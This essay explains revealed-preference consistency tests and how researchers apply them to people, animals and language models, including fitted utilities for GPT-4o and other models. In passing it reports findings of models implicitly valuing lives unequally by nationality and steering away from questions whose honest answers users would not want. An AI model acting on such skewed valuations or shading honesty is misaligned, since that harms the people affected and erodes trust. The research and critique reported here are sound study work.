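On each day the shopper could have bought the other day's basket for 8 coins and turned it down, so Monday's choice shows that they prefer Monday's basket and Tuesday's choice shows that they prefer Tuesday's. No utility function can score each basket higher than the other.

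With more shopping trips, a contradiction can also run through a chain of baskets. Let x_t be the basket an agent buys at prices p_t, and let p_t·x_s be the cost of basket x_s at those prices. If x_s would have cost no more than x_t (p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t), buying x_t reveals that the agent likes x_t at least as much as x_s. If the agent likes x₁ at least as much as x₂, and x₂ at least as much as x₃, it should like x₁ at least as much as x₃. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that whenever such a chain leads from x_t to x_s, x_t was not cheaper than x_s at prices p_s. Comparing pairs of baskets is enough when there are only two goods, because every contradictory chain then contains a pair that contradict each other directly. With three or more goods, the longer chains need checking too.

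The economist Sydney Afriat proved the central theorem in 1967, and Hal Varian later restated it in terms of GARP. In Varian's version, a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that rises with the amount of each good explains all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that if an agent's choices satisfy GARP, therefore, no further test of those choices could show that it was failing to maximise a utility function.

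The theorem also gives a way to check by arithmetic. An observer looks for a score u for each basket and a positive number λ for each day (roughly, what an extra coin was worth that day) such that, for every pair of days s and t,

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t)

For the bread and cheese, the two conditions are

u_Tue − u_Mon ≤ −2λ_Mon

u_Mon − u_Tue ≤ −2λ_Tue

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_Mon + λ_Tue), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

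Any behaviour fits some goal, but an agent can still fail this test because the test restricts what the goal can be about. The utility function can depend only on what is in the basket, and more must be better. A shopper who enjoys buying whatever costs more would be consistent on both days, but that goal refers to prices, so the test excludes it. Requiring more to be better also rules out a utility function that scores all baskets equally. So the observer still has to decide what kind of thing the agent could care about, even without naming a goal.

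### The efficiency index

Small and large contradictions both violate GARP, so economists usually report how severe the contradiction is. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how far budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. To calculate it, the observer multiplies every budget by a fraction e, from 0 to 1, when working out what the agent could have afforded. The CCEI is the largest e that leaves no contradiction.

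In the example, an e of 0.9 gives the shopper 9 coins a day. The rejected baskets still cost less than that, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 the budget is 8 coins, the rejected baskets are no longer cheaper than the budget, and the contradiction is gone. The index is 0.8, which means that the shopper could be wasting up to a fifth of their money. (A related index measures how much a trader could extract with a money pump. Here it is 4 of the 20 coins, since the trader could buy each basket for 8 on the day the shopper rejects it and sell it for 10 on the other day.)

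The index has a flaw when costs are exactly equal. Suppose the shopper had bought 4 bread and 3 cheese on Tuesday, for 11 coins. At Monday's prices that basket costs exactly 10, the same as Monday's basket, so buying Monday's basket still shows that the shopper likes it at least as much. On Tuesday, Monday's basket would have cost only 8, so GARP fails. But shrinking the budgets even slightly makes Tuesday's basket unaffordable on Monday and removes the contradiction, so the index is 1 even though GARP fails. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids the problem with probability one, provided that the agent spends its whole budget and considers each budget separately.

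Adding choices can lower the index but never raise it, because every old contradiction remains. An index of 0.95 from 50 budgets is more impressive than the same figure from 10, and scores are properly comparable only when they come from the same set of budgets. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, cite evidence that the index is highly sensitive to the design of the experiment, and they doubt that the index describes anything stable about a person.

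### How often random choices pass

Passing the test means little if most random choosers would pass too. Suppose someone picks a random point on each of the two budget lines for bread and cheese, which cross at 3⅓ bread and 3⅓ cheese. The two choices contradict each other only when Monday's has less than 3⅓ bread and Tuesday's has less than 3⅓ cheese. Each of these amounts can range from 0 to 10, so each condition holds a third of the time. Both hold 1 time in 9, so eight in nine random choosers would pass.

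In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by simulating people who choose at random on the actual budgets and recording what share of them break GARP. More budgets help because they give more pairs to compare (2 budgets give one pair, 11 give 55, and 25 give 300), but the budget lines also have to cross. If one line lies entirely above another, no choices on those two lines can contradict each other.

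The layout of the budgets strongly affects how many random choosers the test catches. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) used seven budgets and calculated that these would catch 13% of random choosers, hardly more than the 11% that the two bread-and-cheese budgets catch. A widely used set of 11 budgets would catch 94%. In simulations for one of the language-model experiments described below, 25 budgets with random prices caught 99.9%.

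About 11 well-chosen budgets, or 25 random ones, are enough to detect someone choosing at random between two goods. But an agent can lack a goal without choosing at random. Someone who always spends half their money on each good, without looking at the prices, will pass the test with any number of budgets, because an agent trying to maximize bread × cheese would make the same choices. Someone who buys only bread will also pass.

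### Results from people

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known large experiment on people. It tested 1,182 Dutch households, according to *Who is rational?* (2011), a blog post about the study. Each participant made 25 decisions, dividing tokens between a blue account and a red one, and the computer then paid out one of the two at random. According to the paper's appendix, the computer drew a new budget line each round. A participant who put everything in one account could get at most 100 tokens, and at least one of the two accounts always offered 50 or more.

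Consistency scores varied widely, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth. In a working-paper version, Choi and colleagues report that this estimate controls for current income, education and family structure, and that adding controls for past income, risk tolerance and personality test results changed it little. This suggests the test measures something about how people handle money outside the laboratory. But some unmeasured trait could affect both consistency and wealth, so the result doesn't show that consistency made people richer.

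Consistent choices can also be poor ones. If both accounts are equally likely to pay, someone who puts everything in blue even when red offers twice as much accepts a worse gamble. Their choices still satisfy GARP, because a utility function that counts only blue tokens explains all 25 decisions.

Strict consistency becomes rare when the test gets harder. Aguiar and Kashaev reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 154 people each faced 50 budgets with three goods. Of these people, 20 satisfied GARP, and the average efficiency index was 0.870. Most people were therefore not exactly maximising any utility function of the permitted kind, though many came fairly close.

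### Results from monkeys and worms

In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught capuchin monkeys to trade metal discs for food. At first, three monkeys each had 12 discs per session, and one disc bought a piece of apple or a piece of another treat (grapes or gelatin). Once a monkey's choices had settled, the experimenters halved the price of apple and cut the budget to 9 or 10 discs, so that the monkey could just about afford what it had bought before. Under GARP, it should then eat at least as much apple as before.

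All three monkeys passed the GARP test. FL raised the share of discs it spent on apple from 47% to 69%, and NN from 42% to 64%. But AG spent 51% before and 50% after, and got more apple only because each disc now bought twice as much. The paper notes that AG might have had preferences for which an even split is best, or might have been ignoring the prices, and that many kinds of random behaviour would pass a test with a single price change. Because GARP was so easy to satisfy, FL's and NN's responses to the price are stronger evidence than the fact that they passed.

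The same colony then showed a preference that the amount of food alone would not predict. One experimenter held out one piece of apple and half the time added another. A second held out two pieces and half the time took one away. Both were equally likely to give one piece or two, yet five monkeys traded with the first experimenter 71% of the time. They seemed to care about the difference between what they saw and what they received.

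*Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility compatible with basic principles of revealed preference theory* (Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz, 2017) reports far more data, collected from two rhesus monkeys over several months. On a touch screen, each monkey chose between two options, each a pair of drinks such as blackcurrant juice with grape juice. The researchers varied the amounts until the monkey chose both options equally often, and found 921 of these points of indifference. One monkey, for example, would give up about 0.2 ml of blackcurrant juice for 0.1 ml of grape juice.

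The researchers then tested chains of preferences. The most demanding version had 106 tests, in which a monkey's preference between two bundles should follow from its preferences involving a third or fourth bundle in between. On average, the monkeys went against the expected order in 0.4% to 8.5% of trials, and an index like Afriat's ranged from 0.83 to 1. The monkeys' choices varied, so the researchers counted a bundle as preferred if the monkey chose it more often. This is reasonable for noisy choices, but it weakens the test, because a monkey that picks A over B in 60% of trials counts as consistently preferring A. Under the ordinary rule, the other 40% could count as contradictions.

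Katzen and colleagues tested worms that have only 302 neurons. They held each worm between two streams of bacteria, one more nutritious than the other, and counted how often its throat pumped in each. A thinner stream gave less food per pump, so the researchers treated it as having a higher price. Worms ate more of a food when its relative price fell, and they ate mostly the less nutritious food when the better one was dilute enough. Their choices contained no GARP violations.

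The team recognised that seven budgets made this an easy test to pass. They fitted a curve to the choices and estimated from it that worms would have at least a 98% chance of passing on the standard 11 budgets. But each worm faced only one budget, and the team applied GARP to the averages for each group. These averages were consistent, but the experiment could not show whether any individual worm was, because a group's average choices can be consistent even when its members choose erratically.

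### Third options

Another way to look for contradictions is to add an option. An agent that picks A over B should not switch to B when someone adds a third option, C, that it likes less than either. The rhesus monkeys passed this test too. In 1,438 choices, they preferred the same bundle whether the researchers offered two or three.

In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell with no brain, foods that differed in quality and in how brightly they were lit, since slime moulds avoid light. The slime mould ranked the options without cycles, but its choices were inconsistent in another way, because adding a third, inferior option made it more likely to choose one of the original foods. It seems to compare options with each other instead of giving each a fixed value.

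The same year, Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt published a similar experiment on ants choosing a nest. Individual ants changed their preference between two nests when a third, worse one was added, but colonies did not. So whether the choices were consistent depended on whether the observer treated the ant or the colony as the agent. An organisation might also make consistent choices even if its members don't, and testing the members separately would miss this.

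### When a contradiction is sensible

An agent's preferences may have changed between two choices for a good reason. If Monday's cheese turned out to be mouldy, the shopper has reason to buy mostly bread on Tuesday, and the contradiction in the table disappears. A third option can also give the agent information about the first two. In an example from Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), a diner orders salmon rather than steak, then switches to steak on hearing that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs, which suggest a skilled cook.

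An animal's preferences also change with how much it has eaten or drunk. When Pastor-Bernier and colleagues gave their monkeys 100 to 175 ml of grape juice before a session, the monkeys would give up much less blackcurrant juice to get more grape juice. Yamada, Tymula and colleagues (2013), in *Thirst-dependent risk preferences in monkeys identify a primitive form of wealth*, found that thirsty monkeys were more averse to risk. Choices pooled from before and after a drink could therefore contradict each other even if the animal was consistent at each moment. This is one reason Katzen's team let their worms feed for only 12 minutes.

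Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, had marmosets choose between two foods at a time from a set of five when they were sated, less sated or hungry. Their choices were most consistent when they were hungry. Perhaps a sated marmoset has preferences but little reason to choose carefully. If so, a low consistency score may come from low motivation as easily as from inconsistent preferences.

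An observer can deal with such changes by testing the agent in one state at a time, or by letting the utility function depend on the state. But the observer has to limit which differences count as a change of state, because any behaviour passes the test if every choice is treated as made in a different state. The lapwing that left its nest early for a dog and late for a sheep was not contradicting itself, but an observer can conclude this only by judging that the difference between dogs and sheep mattered to it. To decide which differences can excuse a contradiction, the observer needs some idea of what the agent is trying to achieve, even though the test itself doesn't specify a goal.

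### Budget tests on language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each task the model divided 100 points between two goods. The four versions used two risky assets, a payment today and one in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran 100 sets of 25 tasks for each version and gave the same tasks to a sample of Americans. They also tried two changes to the format. The table shows the average efficiency index.

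| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, menu of 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now and later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original format, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people, and raising its temperature, a setting that makes its answers more random, barely changed its scores. But rewording the prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit" lowered its scores sharply, even though the budgets were the same. With the original wording, the model reliably bought less of a good when its price rose. After the rewording, its purchases of risky assets hardly responded to price, and for payments to itself and a stranger, it tended to buy more of whichever was more expensive, like the shopper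 with the bread and cheese. The changes in format also lowered people's scores, but by less.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model relied on patterns common in its training text. "Split it 50-50" is a frequent phrase in text about dividing money, and the model drifted towards the midpoint when the prices looked unfamiliar. When given a menu, it tended to pick the first or last option. They did not test these explanations, but the drop is good evidence that the near-perfect scores depended on the format.

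GPT-3.5 is several generations old. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports average consistency scores on risky choices of 1.000 for newer GPT and DeepSeek models, 0.980 for Qwen and 0.953 for Llama. Averages from earlier experiments on people ranged from 0.881 to 0.980. On choices about sharing money, the four model families scored between 0.968 and 0.999. Random choosers scored significantly lower than all of them. Because the models' scores are so close to the maximum of 1, the standard test now reveals little about which of the better models is more consistent.

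Other work has looked for conditions that lower the scores. GPT-3.5 scored about the same when told to act as a child, an elderly person or someone with a college education. Andrews cites a 2025 paper by Wen in which assigning expert roles, such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist", substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Seror adapted GARP and the efficiency index to moral choices in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), and the results varied between models. A model may therefore be consistent about tomatoes and inconsistent about ethics, or consistent only in some roles. If the same model makes different choices as an economist and as a biologist, an observer could count it as one inconsistent agent or two consistent ones. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each batch of questions.

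Using more goods and more budgets should make the test harder to pass. Andrews notes that GPT-3.5 faced only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, and that researchers can collect far more choices from a language model than from a person. An obvious next step is to give language models the experiment with three goods and 50 budgets, which 134 of 154 people failed. Andrews also proposes asking the same question in several wordings and counting contradictions between the answers, which would have exposed the weakness in GPT-3.5.

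He also suggests using the results in training, by penalising a model in proportion to how far its efficiency index falls below 1. This needs no human labels, since the model's own answers supply the data. This training could make models more reliable, but a high score on the same kind of test would then be weaker evidence that a model had stable preferences of its own.

### What a near-perfect score leaves open

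*The Impact of Menstrual Cycle Phase on Economic Choice and Rationality*, a study in which women chose between combinations of milk and cookies, gives a common interpretation of the test. Someone who breaks GARP from moment to moment cannot be pursuing a single stable goal, while someone who satisfies it can be described as pursuing one. The paper adds that further analysis can then determine exactly what that goal is, but a finite set of choices is not enough to do this.

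Suppose a second shopper, with the same prices and budgets as the first, buys 6 bread and 2 cheese on Monday, and 2 bread and 6 cheese on Tuesday. Neither basket was affordable on the other day, so the choices don't contradict each other. A shopper maximising (bread + 2) × (cheese + 2) would buy exactly these baskets, and so would one maximising bread^0.37 + cheese^0.37 (with the exponent rounded). The two functions lead to different purchases at other prices. If bread cost 1 coin and cheese cost 8, a shopper with 10 coins would buy no cheese under the first function, but would spend about 2.3 coins on it under the second.

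Passing the test does allow some prediction. If each good cost 1 coin and the second shopper had 8 coins, GARP would require them to buy between 2 and 6 units of bread, because any other amount would contradict their choice on Monday or Tuesday. This rules out half of the budget line even though the observer doesn't know the utility function. Observing more choices narrows such ranges, and researchers can also estimate a single utility function if they assume its general form.

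Chen and colleagues estimated two numbers for each version of the task, the weight on one of the goods and the curvature of the utility function. For people, the weights ranged from 0.513 to 0.735 and the curvatures from 0.330 to 0.981, as one would expect if people feel differently about risk, delay, strangers and meat. For GPT-3.5, the weights ranged only from 0.501 to 0.512 and the curvatures from 0.466 to 0.520, which gives some reason to doubt that the model had preferences about the goods.

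If both numbers were exactly 0.5, the best choice would be to divide the points in the same ratio as the two exchange rates in the prompt. With rates of 1 and 3 units per point, for example, the model would put 25 points on the first good and 75 on the second. So a model that merely copied the ratio of the rates, whatever the goods were, would look like a consistent maximiser with nearly the same tastes that GPT-3.5 appeared to have. The estimates don't prove that GPT-3.5 did this, but a perfect efficiency index couldn't rule it out. GPT-3.5 also received nothing for its points, unlike the capuchins, which ate the apples they bought.

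Even a real and stable goal could be a bad one, as Andrews stresses.

An agent can get a perfect score without using a utility function to choose. To train a forecasting model on consistent purchases, Aguiar and Kashaev generated 50,000 artificial shoppers. For each budget, their program draws random baskets until it finds one that doesn't violate GARP when combined with the shopper's earlier purchases. Each finished history of 50 purchases therefore satisfies GARP, and by Afriat's theorem some utility function explains it perfectly. But the program never used that function to choose the baskets, and different random draws would have led to a different function.

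## Fitting a utility function to a language model's choices

Budget tests need goods that come in quantities and have prices. Outcomes such as introducing a carbon tax or saving an AI system from deletion have neither. To measure a language model's preferences among such outcomes, researchers ask it to choose between two at a time, thousands of times, and look for one set of scores that reproduces its choices.

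### From pairs of choices to a scale

The observer writes each outcome as a short sentence, shows the model two of them and asks which it prefers, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". The observer repeats the question, ideally with different wording, and swaps the order of the outcomes half the time because many models tend to pick one letter. This gives a frequency for each pair, such as choosing a horse over a kayak 15 times out of 20. Variation between runs is useful here because a 55% preference is weaker than a 95% one, whereas error-incoherence treats that variation as part of the model's error.

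A random-utility model turns the frequencies into scores. It treats each choice as a comparison between two utilities with some random noise added, so the better outcome usually wins but not always. In the Bradley–Terry version,

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_x − u_y))

which means that the odds of choosing x over y are e^(u_x − u_y). The Thurstone version draws each outcome's utility from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ², so that

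P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Here are two invented sets of choices among three gifts.

| Pair | Choices that fit one scale | Choices that cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Horse over kayak | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Kayak over parrot | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Horse over parrot | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

In the first set, the odds are 3 to 1 for the horse over the kayak and 3 to 1 for the kayak over the parrot. Bradley–Terry multiplies them and predicts 9 to 1 for the horse over the parrot, which is 18 of 20. Utilities of 0 for the parrot, 1.10 for the kayak and 2.20 for the horse therefore reproduce all three rows. (A Thurstone model with equal variances would predict 91% in the last row instead of 90%.)

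In the second set, every gift wins 20 of its 40 comparisons. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives them all the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair. A Thurstone model can fit slightly better by adjusting the variances, but it always predicts that the gift with the higher mean wins more often, so it can't predict the more frequent winner correctly in all three pairs.

If the horse had beaten the parrot in 11 of 20 trials, there would be no cycle, and a ranking would correctly predict the winner of each pair. But the frequencies would fit Bradley–Terry badly, because 55% is far below the 90% calculated from the other two rows. Predicting winners is therefore an easier test to pass than matching frequencies.

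A good fit means little unless the model also has clear preferences, because a model that picks either option with equal probability every time also fits, with equal utilities for everything. Three outcomes give only three pairs, which are a very weak test of a scale with two gaps to estimate. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs and only 499 gaps, so an observer can fit the utilities to some of the pairs and see how well they predict the rest.

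### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstone utilities to the choices of 23 language models. Their 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They asked most questions ten times and presented the options in both orders. To reduce the number of queries, a program chose which pairs to ask about next, favouring those whose current estimated utilities were close.

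The team used scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to compare the models' capability. More capable models chose more decisively, which the team interpreted as a sign that their preferences were more complete. Decisiveness is only a proxy for completeness, since exact indifference also satisfies it. Cycles were rarer in more capable models and made up less than 1% of sampled triples for the largest ones. If a coin toss decided the winner of each pair, 25% of triples would cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately.

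Other tests supported the same conclusion. The more capable a model was, the closer its utility for a gamble came to the average utility of the possible results. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense", and that some were alarming. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

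They calculated these exchange rates by fitting a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country, then finding the numbers of lives that had equal utility. If two countries share the same a, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). With a = 1, a tenfold rate requires a utility gap of 2.3. Under Bradley–Terry, a model with that gap would favour one country 91% of the time when the numbers of lives were equal. With a = 0.1, a gap of 0.23 is enough, and the model would favour that country only 56% of the time. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries, or from a slight preference in a model whose choices depend only weakly on the number of lives.

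### Forced choices and favourite letters

The country ranking may depend on forcing the model to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had a model rate the value of lives in different countries on two scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, a ranking of countries appeared. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, the scores were much more uniform. The forced choice may create the appearance of a preference the model doesn't have, or the model may have a slight preference that the midpoint hides, as someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may say "either". Mazeika and colleagues are closer to the second view, since they note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked outright. Either way, a forced choice alone can't show that a preference is strong enough to matter.

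Some models also choose the same letter regardless of what it stands for. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always picking "A" is how the model expresses indifference, so they count it as a 50–50 preference. They support this by showing that averaging over both orders greatly improves the fit on held-out pairs.

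But a constant bias towards "A" would produce the same results. It would decide close calls but be too weak to overturn clear preferences, and averaging over both orders would cancel it. So averaging makes sense under either explanation, but the better fit doesn't show that the model is expressing anything by its choice of letter.

### Learned patterns and borrowed preferences

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether changing the question changed the utilities. They translated it into seven languages, added typos, rephrased it, relabelled the options and placed it inside software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from the different versions were highly correlated, which is good evidence that they don't depend on one particular prompt.

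This consistency is weaker evidence that the scores are the model's own preferences, because the training text already contains a rough ranking of these outcomes. Most people who write about such things prefer $500,000 to $10, and less poverty to an asteroid strike. A model that imitated a typical writer could make consistent choices in any language without pursuing anything. A larger model would probably imitate more consistently, so the trend with capability fits this explanation too.

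Mazeika and colleagues accept that shared training data probably explains why larger models have more similar utilities. But they argue that the utilities have far more structure than a collection of biases, and that models act on them in open-ended answers. They also trained linear predictors to estimate the utilities from a model's internal activity, and these worked better for larger models. This shows that the model computes something closely related to the utilities, but a model that was good at predicting what a typical writer would prefer might compute the same thing.

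Another of their experiments makes it harder to say whose preferences the fitted utilities describe. They told a model that it was a particular politician and fitted utilities to its answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The same model can therefore express very different preferences, and its default ones may belong to the assistant character it learned in training. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's preferences change with the context in which people deploy it, and notes that the Thurstone fit treats leftover inconsistencies as random variation. Pooling answers from different contexts therefore makes systematic changes in preference look like noise.

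### Stronger and weaker versions of an outcome

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to similar outcomes that aren't on the list. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, took outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checking the resulting seven-step ladders, they kept 100. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. As an outcome improves, a model should choose it over a given alternative at least as often as before.

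The table shows how often GPT-5.4 models passed, meaning that the frequency never fell at any of the seven steps.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning improved consistency at every size, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models are. Their test is strict, since a single drop from 50% to 48% fails the whole ladder, but they also used gentler measures of the trend. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, judged which version of each outcome was better, so some failures could be disagreements with the judge.

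By contrast, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) again found that cycles become rarer with capability, in 20 models ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. The two results are compatible, because cycles among very different outcomes can disappear while a model still handles small differences between similar outcomes erratically. A comparison of three sizes from one family is also weaker evidence about a general trend than a comparison of 20 models with a wide range of abilities.

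### Orderly about money, sensitive to labels

For a model that answers with one letter, the random-utility formula describes exactly how the model chooses. The model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) an internal score, called a logit, and chooses a token with probability proportional to e^(logit/temperature). *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this is mathematically the same as adding random noise to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. When there are only two letters to choose from, the random-utility formula is the Bradley–Terry formula.

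Within a single prompt, some utility function will fit the choices of any language model that works this way, however confused those choices are. This resembles the result that every policy maximises some utility function. Testing for coherence therefore requires checking whether the same utilities turn up in different prompts.

Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between investments described by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. Each test below has a maximum score of 1.

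| Test | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers an investment with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Has no cycles among three investments | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Keeps the same odds when a clearly worse third option appears | 0.122 | 0.920 |
| Gives identical investments equal chances | 0.000 | 0.836 |

The models' choices responded consistently to the economic content, but they also responded to features that should not matter. A score of 0.122 on the third test corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds between the original two options. Odds of 3 to 1, for example, could become 45 to 1. Buchanan and Foster found that the ranking of two options stayed fairly stable, but the strength of the preference did not. This matters for any method that infers utilities from choice frequencies, because the frequencies determine the size of the gaps between utilities.

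A high score on the third test can also come from weak preferences. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, but its choices responded least to a higher return, so it had little preference for a third option to change. Gemma 4 scored lowest, and its choices responded most to a higher return. The pattern has exceptions, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which responded strongly to returns and still scored 0.802.

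Buchanan and Foster then fitted the utility function V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. Every model was risk-averse, but the estimates of β varied almost fourfold. Suppose one investment has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 14% and 40%. The second has the higher utility at the β estimated for GPT-4o mini (0.004), but the first does at the β estimated for GPT-4o (0.007). The fitted function therefore predicts choices that a model might not make.

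They also tested the method on a model whose utility function they knew. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose according to β = 0.0001, and separately according to β = 0.0045, then estimated β from choices not used in training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. So the method can recover a simple utility function when the model's choices follow one and the observer assumes the right form for it. It is still unknown whether a model's default preferences would hold after a long chain of reasoning or apply beyond investments.

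In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assumed more about the goal. They asked models what someone would say about a friend's disappointing cake, for example, and fitted weights to three aims: being informative, being kind, and appearing to care about both. When a prompt told the models to be informative or kind, the weights shifted as expected. On held-out data, the fitted weights had about half the squared error of randomly chosen ones (0.03 against 0.06). The results are easy to interpret because the aims are named in advance, but researchers cannot use this method to discover an aim they left out.

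### Prices that don't fit one scale

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, used dollar amounts, which allow a stricter test than rankings. They gave six models a short description of a user's wishes, such as keeping the fare low, and questioned them about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. They asked for the most the user would pay for an item. They also presented two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

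Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $300 for a flight on sale at $220, and up to $400 for one on sale at $360. The first flight leaves the user $80 better off and the second only $40, so the second would have to become $40 cheaper to match it. If the model answers instead that the second could cost $20 more, its answers contradict each other, and an assistant would recommend a different flight depending on which question it used. (These figures are invented.)

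For each model and each of nine combinations of user and market, Ford and colleagues found the dollar values that came closest to reproducing the average answers. No model's answers could be fitted in all nine combinations. Five models failed in all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The typical remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. Qwen had the largest error on hotels but failed least often, perhaps because its answers varied more between calls, which makes a steady contradiction harder to detect.

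Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question disagreed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of comparisons and clearly favoured different offers in 2% to 12.5%. Breaking a comparison into small steps also changed the total. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen, though this experiment covered only four examples.

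The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user however much they have already spent. A traveller with a fixed budget could violate that assumption without being confused. People also give inconsistent answers to questions about what they would pay. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so their results do not show that the models are less consistent than people.

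The results show that the six models don't reliably draw on one set of dollar values for a user when the form of the question changes. That is a direct problem for software that turns such answers into a utility function and then acts on it. The results don't show whether the models have stable preferences of their own, because a model could estimate someone else's values badly despite having such preferences, or well without having any. They do give a reason to test a model's own preferences in more than one format, since Mazeika's main data came from a single kind of question.

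### Stated and revealed preferences

A fitted utility function might describe only how a model answers questions about preferences. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in specific scenarios. The share of choices following a given principle differed between the general questions and the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it did not take a side on most of the general questions.

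The sizes of these gaps are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, but would not swerve a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but someone could hold both views, since the general question was not about sacrificing two. Another general question was whether people value looks over money in a partner, which is about people's preferences and not the model's. The study does show that small changes of context can reverse a choice. When the person choosing a partner changed from Peter to Kate, GPT-4.1 switched from the more attractive candidate to the richer one, and explained the choice without mentioning gender.

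Wang and colleagues object that these scenarios were still hypothetical, so the models' choices had no consequences. In their experiments, a model names one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then has to do it. They fitted Bradley–Terry scores with an extra term for bias toward each option's letter. Models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answers the user would not want to hear, with fitted odds of about 6 to 1 against choosing them when other features were equal.

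Having to do the chosen task ties the choice to an action. It also gives a person a reason to choose carefully, because a boring hour is unpleasant. We don't know whether a language model has any similar reason, so the design shows that the model has a stable tendency to choose certain tasks, but not that it cares which one it gets.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's fitted preferences motivate it. They offered models outcomes with high fitted utility in return for good essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. Judges who didn't know about the offers then rated the work. Wang and colleagues summarise the result as no reliable effect. This doesn't prove that the preferences have no influence on behaviour, because a model might already have been doing its best or have had no reason to believe the promise. But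 Zhou and Ackerman are right that coherent choices alone are not evidence that a preference affects behaviour outside those choices.

### What to report

Anyone who fits a utility function to a model's choices should report its accuracy on pairs left out of the fit, along with the share of pairs on which the model had a clear preference. They should report separately how well the function predicts which option the model prefers and how often the model chooses it, because a function can rank outcomes correctly and still get the gaps between them badly wrong. Some of the held-out pairs should include stronger or weaker versions of the original outcomes, since a scale that only works for the original list is of little use for predicting the model's next choices.

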